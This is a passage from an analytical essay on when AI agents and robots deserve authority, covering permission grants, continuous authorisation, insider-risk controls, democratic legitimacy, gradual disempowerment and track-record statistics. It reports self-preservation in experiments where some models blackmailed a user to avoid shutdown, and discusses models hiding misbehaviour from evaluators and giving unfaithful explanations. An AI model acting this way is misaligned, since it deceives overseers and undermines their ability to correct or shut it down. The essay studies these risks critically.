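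A supporter of the performance view will point out that harm per task has halved, from 0.001 to 0.0005, and that the company gets a hundred times as much work done. That is a fair reply if the harm is repairable and falls on the company, but a poor one if it falls on somebody else or if one bad case could be ruinous. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the old model's misbehaviours would destroy the company, and that the new model's wider access raises this to 5 in 10,000. The chance of at least one such case rises from 0.1% to about 5%, and the company's earlier savings could not make up for its destruction.

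Anthropic's risk ratings are judgements, not outputs of a formula like this one, so they can't show by what multiple the risk has changed, but they have moved in the direction the example suggests. The company had rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings to "low". Anthropic repeated that rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1, and explained that recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. A company's assessment of its own product deserves some suspicion, but it is easier to believe when the company reports more risk than before.

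### Permission for one task, in one place, for now

A robot that carries boxes safely around a warehouse may be dangerous in a care home, where residents are frail and some are confused. In *ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance, unrelated to the TrustX framework with the same initials), Eide and Holt (2026) argue that capability is a property of the robot, while permission depends on where it works, whom it works among and who supervises it. If a resident tells a robot to give her insulin, it should politely decline, call a nurse and record the request, even if it could give a perfect injection, because nobody has authorised it to handle medication.

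Eide and Holt propose three layers of checks. A laboratory tests how safely the AI model responds to physical dangers, an independent body certifies the whole robot, and the operator of a site authorises its use there. Each authorisation, which they call a grant, covers one robot, one class of task and one site. A robot can hold several grants with different levels of autonomy, and a good record in an institution can't support a grant in a private home.

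In the worked example, a robot delivers meals in a care home. The certifying body scores it on eight dimensions, and its weighted average is 857. But it scores only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below an illustrative minimum of 750, so it gets only a conditional pass. This illustrates the separate-conditions view, because a strong average can't make up for one weak score. The robot starts under supervision and can earn more autonomy after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, if it also meets some other conditions. If it later fails to keep up the required standard, its grant of autonomy is automatically suspended and drops a level.

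Eide and Holt acknowledge that these thresholds are untested, and the one for interventions is weak. It allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them twice as often as the rule permits would still pass about 41% of the time. Eide and Holt also both work for Wybe Labs, which developed two of the three layers.

Their main evidence doesn't quite fit their thesis, either. They cite Google DeepMind tests in which leading models of 2025, now several generations old, broke at least 30% of the physical safety constraints that applied to a particular robot's body. A robot that does this is performing badly, so the performance view would keep it out of the care home too. The harder case for that view is a robot that performs well and still lacks permission, like the one with the insulin. Even there, a supporter could say that nobody has measured how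 well the robot gives injections to these residents, with these nurses on duty, and that such a measurement would weaken the objection.

The other half of the argument concerns time. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that reduces an agent's authority when the evidence for it stops applying. Evidence can be perfectly sound and yet no longer relevant. If the software company's supplier replaces the model behind its agent, the old model's record remains true but says little about the new one. Shajari therefore counts a piece of evidence e at time t only if two conditions hold:

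Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X<sub>t</sub>)

where X<sub>t</sub> is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The owner first sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. The software checks which evidence is both valid and applicable, then which claims about the agent that evidence still supports. A policy turns those claims into a current level of authority, at or below the ceiling. Whenever that level changes, a version number goes up, and an action that the software approved under the old number needs fresh approval.

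Shajari tried this with an agent that trades shares through a simulated broker. The owner's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and in a familiar market the policy let the agent trade up to $10,000 by itself. Shajari then switched the market to a condition that the agent's evaluation had not covered. The model, its tools and its credentials stayed the same, but the agent could now only propose practice orders of up to $1,000, for a person to approve. The agent regained its earlier authority when the familiar market returned. In another test, the software approved an order, then refused it after a similar change. Changing a dashboard's colour theme, which no evidence depended on, had no effect.

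In another test, Shajari applied two policies to the same evidence in the same unfamiliar market. The cautious policy ended live trading, while the more tolerant one still allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The difference came entirely from how much risk the owner would accept. The performance view also requires this choice, although it is easy to overlook when someone has already chosen the figures in the review rule.

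The results show that the program does what Shajari designed it to do in one simulated domain, but not that it would have prevented losses in a real market. Shajari, who wrote the framework, the program and the tests, uses the label "independent researcher" but gives a contact address at TotalTrust and has two Canadian patent applications pending in this area. The program also didn't have to detect that the market had changed, because the tests supplied that information. In real use, someone or something would have to detect the change, and the agent would keep its old authority until then. Shajari also points out that an attacker might fake signs of trouble to keep an agent permanently restricted.

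Much of this is compatible with the performance view, whose supporters already agree that a test has to resemble actual use. The two sides disagree about what should happen before anyone has evidence for the new conditions. If a company waits for the error rate to rise before it reduces an agent's authority, the evidence comes from errors that affect its customers. Under Shajari's rule, the agent loses authority first and regains it when somebody has evidence for the new conditions. The company loses useful work whenever the agent would have performed well anyway, but that loss is easier to justify when a single error could do more damage.

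### Why companies audit good employees

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary office practice. He advises companies to treat AI models like powerful insiders, people who already have access to important systems. Any capable actor with that much access, malicious or not, can make a mistake or come under someone else's control. Companies have spent decades learning to limit the damage by giving each person an identity and restricted access, keeping logs and building barriers between systems. Nadella wants companies to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counts seven rules in the proposal.

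Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so the advice suits its business, but the practice is much older than the software. Neely (2026) notes in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that a bank doesn't let a brilliant analyst sign for payments from its treasury account. People don't see this restriction as a criticism of the analyst's ability.

Barings Bank shows why the distinction matters. In the early 1990s Nick Leeson appeared to be one of its best traders. He also ran the Singapore office that recorded and settled his trades, and he used that position to hide losses that had reached £827 million when the bank collapsed in 1995. More excellent performance figures would not have helped his superiors, because Leeson controlled the records that the figures came from. An AI agent that writes code, tests it and reports the results is in much the same position unless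 something outside its control checks the report.

Nadella's comparison is incomplete because audits and permissions are only part of what keeps employees honest. Shajari lists other factors and doubts that software has straightforward equivalents for several of them. The table compares the main ones.

| Safeguard | Effect on an employee | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | One person can't both request and approve a payment | Another program or a person approves the agent's actions |
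| Supervision | A manager notices trouble and steps in | Logs, automated monitoring and a way to stop the agent |
| Liability | Fear of a lawsuit or prison deters fraud | None for the agent, though its developer or user may have to pay |
| Career | Fear of dismissal and a bad reference deters misconduct | The developer can retrain or withdraw the model, with no known deterrent effect |
| Conscience | The employee refuses to do something wrong even when unobserved | Training may produce similar behaviour, but somebody has to establish that it has |

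The career row may be worse than blank for AI systems, because the threat of replacement could make an agent behave worse. Lynch and colleagues recall experiments from the previous year in which some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were artificial, but they don't support the idea that such a threat would improve an agent's behavior.

Software is easier to oversee than an employee in some ways. A company can record every command an agent issues, run it a thousand times on the same problem and stop it in the middle of a task, which no employee would accept. The lack of other safeguards is therefore a reason to strengthen the available ones, but it doesn't show that an agent can never deserve as much authority as a person. Nadella relies heavily on these controls and deliberately sets alignment aside as a hard problem. Of Anthropic's pillars, his approach depends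 almost entirely on monitoring and security. This is a sensible starting point for a company that can build barriers around a model but can't retrain it, though any weakness in those barriers then matters more.

### Are the conditions just more evidence?

Supporters of the performance view have a good general reply to these arguments. They say alignment matters only because a misaligned agent will cause harm, monitoring only because it catches harm early, and an audit only because it shows whether the accounts are right. On this view, each condition is further evidence about outcomes, so a company should combine all the evidence into one estimate of expected harm, compare it with the expected benefit and act on the result.

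This account of why the conditions matter is largely right, and Anthropic's own reasoning supports it. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, sets out the structure of the company's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment into several kinds. For each kind, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely the safeguards are to fail, then multiplies the three, so one condition can make up for another. For severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything a model does, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe, and it relies mainly on its belief that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anyone who strictly holds that each condition must be met separately should object to this.

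The problem with this reply is the source of the estimates. According to the same post, the most important claim in Anthropic's argument is the assumption that its models can't reliably hide misbehaviour. Many of the later steps depend on this assumption because they treat the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it, and that evidence would be much weaker if the models could hide what they do. In the April assessment, Anthropic used its tests of a model's ability to act covertly as evidence for both pillars.

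Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious attempt at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that such an attempt gets past the safeguards at 1 in 1,000, for a combined chance of one in a million. Both figures assume that the model can't hide misbehaviour. If there is a 1% chance that this assumption is wrong, and each figure should be 1 in 10 if it is, then the overall chance is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original estimate. The developer needs evidence for one figure that would hold up even if the evidence for the other turned out to be worthless, and stating either figure more precisely doesn't provide that.

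That is the best reason to keep the conditions separate even if only outcomes matter. A good record can't make up for a lack of monitoring in particular, because without monitoring a company doesn't know what the record is. The software company could reasonably accept a slightly worse test score in exchange for much better logs, but an excellent test score would not justify going without logs.

The argument from skill and character also holds up against the reply, because past outcomes are weak evidence about behaviour that depends on whether anyone is watching. Most of the argument about stakes and much of the argument about context reduce to calculations that a careful supporter of the performance view would make anyway.

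Accountability is harder to turn into evidence about outcomes. Imagine two companies whose agents harm customers equally often. At one, an injured customer can find out what happened and knows whom to claim against. At the other, the company blames the model's developer, the developer blames the way the company set up the agent, and the customer gets nothing. An estimate of expected harm could include the unpaid compensation, but not the customer's complaint that nobody has to explain what happened. Nadella says bluntly that a provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility for what a model does on the company's behalf. Eide and Holt would require every site to name a responsible person before a robot starts work there. This would be easy to do, and no improvement in the robot would make it unnecessary.

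## The case that some decisions should stay with people however well AI performs

A care-home robot may decline to inject insulin because it lacks permission, even though it has the skill. People who think some decisions should be reserved for humans believe that AI systems can likewise have the skill to make public decisions but lack permission to make them. Many also worry that people who hand over enough decisions may lose the power to take them back.

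### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund defended the point about permission in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He began with the case for what he called epistocracy, or rule by those who know best:

1. Some political decisions really are better than others.
2. Some people are better than the rest at telling which ones.
3. Therefore those people should rule.

Estlund accepted both premises but denied that the conclusion follows. He called the mistake the expert/boss fallacy and offered a reply to anyone who makes it: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The argument needs a further premise about what gives one person the right to rule another. Estlund thought such a right requires a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, meaning roughly every reasonable one.

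Experts have trouble meeting that requirement. Suppose a country lets only university graduates vote, because on average they know more about politics. Graduates also tend to differ from other people in income and upbringing, and they may share an unidentified bias whose harm outweighs the benefit of their knowledge. A non-graduate can reasonably suspect this without being able to prove it. On Estlund's premise, that suspicion is enough to defeat the graduates' claim.

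Results still matter to Estlund. A coin toss treats everyone equally, but nobody wants to set tax rates that way. He held that democracy has the right to rule because reasonable people could all accept it as a procedure and because it tends to do better than chance. A jury's acquittal is similarly binding even if it is mistaken, and a bystander who knows the truth doesn't gain the right to lock the defendant up.

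If an AI system replaces the graduates in the argument, even a perfect test record strengthens only the premise about who knows best. The replacement changes the worry about hidden bias more, because engineers can test an AI system on a million invented cases and vary one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a social class. But engineers can find bias only relative to some standard of a good decision, and citizens disagree about that standard. Citizens may also distrust the few companies that trained the system.

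Richard Arneson rejects Estlund's approach. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), he argued that nobody has a basic right to power over other people, and that a vote is a small amount of such power. In his view, power is justified when it produces better results than any alternative would, above all by better protecting people's fundamental rights. He holds that democracy usually passes this test, but that if another procedure did better in the long run, it would be the legitimate one.

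Jason Brennan drew practical conclusions from a similar view in *Against Democracy* (2016). He also used the example of a jury. If jurors convict a man without paying attention to the evidence, he can complain that he had a right to a competent jury. Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against an ignorant electorate, whose choices can also deprive them of liberty or property. In one remedy he discusses, every voter takes a short quiz on political facts, and statisticians estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks. That estimate decides the election, which is not far from rule by AI.

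Brennan's jury example shows that a procedure can lose its right to rule through incompetence, but not that competence is enough to confer that right. Nobody thinks the best-informed person in the public gallery should replace the jury. Arneson could answer that such a rule would work badly over thousands of trials, because too many people would claim to be the best informed, and he may well be right. A more serious problem for the results view is who decides what counts as success. Waymo's record is so persuasive because everyone agrees that fewer road injuries are better, but people disagree about whether a budget that speeds up growth and closes rural hospitals is a success.

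The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) extends the results view to most high-stakes decisions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that people should eventually let AI systems make these decisions, because the systems could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with a period of very rapid change. The essay would first require strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming. They would also need to have stable preferences but be willing to revise their values for good reasons, and to have done well at lower-stakes work such as running a company. In response to worries about disenfranchisement, the essay notes that voters already hand power to their representatives.

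Voters can remove their representatives at the next election, though, and those representatives didn't get their seats by scoring well on a test. Still, the comparison exposes a limit of Estlund's argument, which doesn't forbid a democracy to delegate. Since 1998 the Bank of England's experts have had the legal power to set interest rates, but the government sets the inflation target, and Parliament can take the power back. Citizens could put an AI system in the Bank's position without committing the expert/boss fallacy. The argument from legitimacy therefore justifies reserving fewer decisions for people than it first appears to. Under that argument, people keep the choice of whether to delegate and on what terms, and they have a reason to worry about any delegation they could not undo.

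### Decisions that nobody can follow

John Danaher applied Estlund's problem to software in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people make decisions. Danaher argued that a legitimate public procedure has to leave room for people to participate in it and understand it. Algorithms that are useful because they find patterns no human could find tend to reduce both participation and understanding. He distinguished this opacity from hiddenness, the more familiar worry that governments and companies collect people's data without their knowledge or consent. A privacy law could address that worry and still leave citizens subject to decisions that nobody can explain.

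Human experts don't pose quite the same problem, because a sceptical citizen can at least ask them for reasons and get other experts to check the answer. Danaher considered several ways to keep people involved, including having humans review the algorithm's decisions, enhancing people's own abilities, and giving each citizen personal software to help them keep up. He doubted that any would be enough. Reviewers who can't follow the reasoning behind a decision can only approve or veto it blindly. But he didn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, whose decisions might be better, and he thought people might have to accept the loss of participation in exchange.

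A fair reply is that few citizens understand the tax code or a central bank's economic model either. Danaher was also writing before language models, which will explain any decision in fluent English, though the explanation may have little to do with how they reached it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always A. The models of the time then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern. A benefits claimant given an explanation like that would be worse off than one given none, because she would waste her appeal on the wrong point.

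### Handovers that add up

Delegating decisions to AI is less risky for a government that can always take back the power to make them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a government may lose this ability without choosing to, even if no AI system disobeys an instruction.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why governments and economies serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers, so neither can neglect people for long without harming itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than voting, and that its importance is hard to see because no society has ever been without it. States that live on oil revenue come closest, and they can often give their citizens less attention because they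 don't need their taxes.

AI could weaken the state's dependence on its citizens in many areas at once. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies needs its citizens' work less. Automated police don't refuse orders, and a government that can predict unrest has less reason to make concessions. Each handover to AI may still look sensible, because services improve, crime falls, and whoever declines will lose ground to a competitor. Elections could continue while politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what existing laws mean.

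Choices that make sense for each town can add up to a bad result for all of them. Suppose 100 towns are each deciding whether to automate their public services. Automating saves a town $10 million a year but slightly weakens voters' control over government everywhere, a loss worth $300,000 a year to each of the 100 towns. Each town therefore comes out $9.7 million ahead by automating, whatever the others do. But if all 100 automate, each is $20 million a year worse off than if none had, because it saves $10 million and loses $30 million.

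Economists would see this as a problem like pollution, and supporters of the performance view could propose the usual remedy of charging each town for the harm it causes. But that remedy needs a body that still answers to voters, and the harm here is that such bodies answer to voters less. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that fixing one problem can create another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people keep their spending power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They expect laws that require human decisions to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money such laws cost, the harder companies and countries will try to get around them.

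In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) gives much the same account of why rulers have needed the people they govern. Dean Ball heads a small team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, and he writes in a personal capacity. He wants human institutions to keep the leading role in world affairs, and he wants any high-stakes AI action that affects bystanders to be traceable to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation.

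The evidence for gradual disempowerment consists of historical parallels and reasoning about incentives, and the parallels are mixed. Norway has become very rich from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries, probably because it already had strong institutions and has kept taxing its citizens heavily. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. After the past year, that assumption seems safer than it did when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. Their claim that people whose influence weakens will lose it permanently is more doubtful, since people have won back power from governments that seemed not to need them. Still, a society can't test the claim by handing everything over. Although the argument is a poor reason to forbid any particular handover, it is a good reason for people to keep the decisions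 on which all the others depend, such as who controls the police and who can switch a system off.

### Should fully autonomous agents exist at all?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), then researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, would stop earlier. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they rank systems by how much control the software has over what happens next. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use, and then whether to continue to another step. At the highest, it writes and runs new code without limits set in advance by people. The researchers considered a range of values, including safety, privacy, security and truthfulness, and concluded that the risks to people grow as people give up more control. For example, an agent can act on a false statement across many systems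 before anyone notices, whereas the same statement in a chat window misleads one reader. They recommend agents with partial autonomy and clear means of human control.

In 1980, for example, American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft. People compared the warning with other systems, which showed no missiles, and realised it was false.

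There are good objections to this argument:

- Evidence that risk rises with autonomy doesn't show that the benefits never rise faster. Driverless cars gave up human control and injured fewer people.
- The check that worked in 1980 was a comparison with independent sensors, and engineers could program a computer to make it.
- The top level covers too much. A coding agent may write and run whatever it likes on an isolated test machine, where it has a great deal of autonomy and almost no authority.
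- If only careful developers observe the ban, the careless ones will build the agents.

The third objection is the most damaging because it suggests that Mitchell and colleagues want to limit the wrong thing. The missile warning was frightening because of its connection to bombers. Mitchell and colleagues have a much stronger case against agents with few limits on both what they do and what they can reach, where the possible loss is unlimited. But anyone who applied the performance view's own calculation would also object to those agents.

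### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, the leading AI companies quarrelled publicly over how much people should hand to AI. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, gave a lecture at Harvard in October and published it on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball claimed that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which machines run companies and governments, because people think it inevitable, not because they agree it is good. He said he despised the idea. He argued that someone told five or ten years ago what AI can do today would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He also admitted that he might be wrong, and that much of liberalism might not survive if companies run entirely by AI began to beat those run by people.

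Ball's evidence about jobs is a reason to expect slower change, but we can't infer from it where the change will stop or how many people in the industry hold the view he attacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, notes that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed that view.

On 25 November Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited a company slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and several public remarks by Amodei besides the one about life-critical cases. In 2024, for instance, he wrote of a possible future economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people,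 perhaps based on human values.

Anthropic's rivals had already criticized the idea of handing control to AI, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

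Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...", which is close to Estlund's position. He opposes letting AI govern society, but he distinguished this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought that automating more of these tasks is often desirable and will save lives, but that it may make sense to slow some automation down to protect jobs, and to limit how far AI develops its own successors without people. According to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese report of the post, he added that people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they still understand and control what matters to them.

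Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Axios stood by its story.

Both accounts could be largely true. Amodei can speak for himself but not for his employees, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. His remark about life-critical cases fits his distinction if he meant tasks like driving. His remark about distributing resources fits it poorly, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, although he was describing a possibility, not recommending it. Mowshowitz found the post consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He thought the Axios framing was uncharitable, because anyone who uses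 a coding agent has already given it some power to decide.

The two companies' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Two critics think both companies avoid the hard part. Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for a project to build machines that replace people, so a company can't make it democratic by promising democratic oversight later. Mowshowitz sees no stable way for people to stay in charge of superintelligent systems once they exist, and knows of no better plan than not building them.

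### Where a task becomes government

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. This concern doesn't depend on his religion, since a company that could blame a legally separate machine for a death would have less reason to prevent it. His list of subjects would keep sentencing under human oversight, but it leaves welfare benefits unclear, and Amodei's distinction doesn't settle benefits either.

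Deciding how much home care a disabled person should receive takes more judgement than paying a fixed sum to every family with a newborn. In Arkansas, nurses used their own judgement to set the hours of state-provided care until 2016, when the state began using an algorithm instead. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. The software was later found to have mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people. Better software would have avoided that mistake, but it would not have settled how much help a person who can't get out of bed alone should get when money is short. The people who chose the algorithm's categories and weights decided that for the whole state, although their choice looked like a technical matter.

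Sentencing contains a similar mixture. A formula can often predict reoffending better than a judge can, so the prediction is a task. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues) that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, a risk score called COMPAS had labelled black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both can be true, as these invented figures show:

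| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk label correct | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Would not reoffend, but labelled high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A "high risk" label can be equally accurate in two groups of offenders, yet people who would not reoffend can be four times as likely to receive it in one group as in the other. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that when the groups reoffend at different rates, no score can in general be fair in both ways unless it predicts perfectly. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and a higher success rate doesn't determine which. A criminal sentence also depends on what the offender deserves, which isn't a prediction.

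In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that judges could consider a COMPAS risk score but could not let it determine the sentence. Supporters of reserving such decisions for people should admit that if judges overrule good predictions as often as clinicians do, some people who would have done no harm will stay in prison, and others will go free and hurt someone.

Judging grant applications looks like the easiest of these decisions to hand over to AI. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports that 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the main American funder of medical research and showed essentially no agreement on how good each one was. All the applications were strong enough to have won funding eventually, which makes agreement harder, but a model would not have to be very good to improve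 on this. Nobody has a right to a grant, and a private foundation can let software spend its money. There is a stronger case for people to decide how much public money goes to cancer and how much to fusion, because taxpayers have no choice about contributing and reasonably disagree about what they want from it.

Research on AI itself is a harder case still. Amodei suggested in 2024 that AI systems may come to lead research groups and give instructions to the people in them. A system that also allocated research funding could influence what its successors are able to do and whether anyone develops ways to check them. A government might sensibly let such a system rank ten thousand biology proposals but not set the budget for building the next system, even if it were the best judge of both.

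## How much a track record can prove

Once people agree that they may hand a task to an AI system, they usually look at its record to decide whether to do it. This works well for common mistakes. The software company's agent makes 200 changes a week and gets about ten wrong, so a month is long enough to tell whether a new model is better. But the company hopes never to see a disaster, and a record without one could belong to a very safe agent or a dangerous one that has been lucky.

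### The rule of three

By the company's own figures, an engineer's review costs $60 per change and prevents about $30 of ordinary damage, so dropping it makes sense only if it prevents less than another $30 of damage from disasters. If a disaster costs $500,000 and reviewers catch 60% of them, disasters would have to occur in fewer than one in 10,000 changes.

Suppose the agent causes a disaster on a share p of its changes, and each change is an independent trial. The chance that n changes in a row all avoid disaster is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

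(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a company that has made 300 changes without a disaster can say with 95% confidence that the disaster rate is below 1 in 100. To say the same of a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 changes without a disaster, which takes nearly three years at 200 a week. If one disaster happens in that time, the requirement rises to about 47,000 changes.

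The test would also reject many agents that are safe enough. An agent that causes a disaster once every 20,000 changes on average is twice as safe as the company requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 changes without a disaster. Even an agent ten times as safe as required would fail about a quarter of the time.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers.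 Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injured people no more often than human drivers do.

Waymo's 271 million miles are strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. If each of the two fatal crashes on its record counts as one death, the distance needed to show parity with human drivers on deaths rises to about 580 million miles.

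*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles, from RAND and others, rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula. The distance needed also depends on how much better the cars are than human drivers. RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles was for proving a 20% improvement. If the cars had a tenth of the human death rate, about 435 million miles would give a better than 90% chance of proving that they are safer than people.

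### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced a more extreme form of this problem decades ago. The usual target for a computer whose failure could bring down an airliner is no more than one such failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examines how anyone could demonstrate that a computer meets this target. By the rule of three, the demonstration would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 340 years for a thousand computers running continuously.

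Butler and Finelli also considered having three teams write the program separately and letting the three versions vote. Each version would then need only modest reliability, provided the versions failed independently. But showing that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as the original problem, and there is reason to doubt that separately written versions fail independently. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately in 1986, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

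Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a clean record should lead somebody to expect. For a person who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, t hours without a failure give a chance of

t ÷ (t + s)

that the next s hours will also pass without one. A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds for the next thousand, but only about one in a million for the next billion. An engineer who is confident about the billion after seeing the thousand must have been confident before the test began.

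### Other evidence

Airliners do fly with such computers, and regulators approve them largely because of how engineers designed and checked them. This suggests the best reply to the rule of three, which is that people can have an opinion about a system's reliability before they see its track record.

Suppose the software company's engineers study what the agent can reach and how it works. They conclude that it is equally likely to be sound, causing one disaster in a million changes, or flawed, causing one in 2,000. A flawed agent would get through 2,800 changes without a disaster only about a quarter of the time. After that many changes without one, the chance that the agent is flawed falls from 50% to 20%, and the expected disaster rate falls to about 1 in 10,000, so the company reaches its target in 14 weeks instead of three years.

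But that result came mostly from the engineers' initial opinion. If they had begun 90% sure that the agent was sound, the company would have met its target before the agent had changed anything. They also assumed only two kinds of agent. An agent that causes a disaster once in every 5,000 changes, on average, is too dangerous for the company, but it would make the same 2,800 changes without a disaster more than half the time.

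Near misses can help too, because they are more common than disasters. The company could count how often the agent tries to delete customer data and the permissions stop it. If there are 50 such attempts for every real disaster, a disaster rate of 1 in 10,000 changes corresponds to an attempt in every 200, and three weeks without an attempt would rule out a higher disaster rate. This estimate is only as good as the figure of 50. The ratio of minor crashes to deaths is well known for human drivers, but a machine may have a different one. For example, Waymo's cars reduced rear-end collisions much less than serious injuries, so judging them by rear-end collisions would have understated their safety. Counting blocked attempts could also hide the danger of an agent that rarely tries anything forbidden but usually succeeds when it does.

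### When the next task is not like the last

All of these calculations assume that the next task is drawn from the same population as the earlier ones. This assumption fails for AI systems in several ways, most obviously because suppliers keep replacing the model.

Anthropic drew on its experience with earlier models when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Those models had shown no sign of a consistent harmful goal, and Anthropic assumed that they could not reliably hide one, so it concluded that its way of building models probably tends not to produce such goals. But the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before. It also discounted its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, since those had used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

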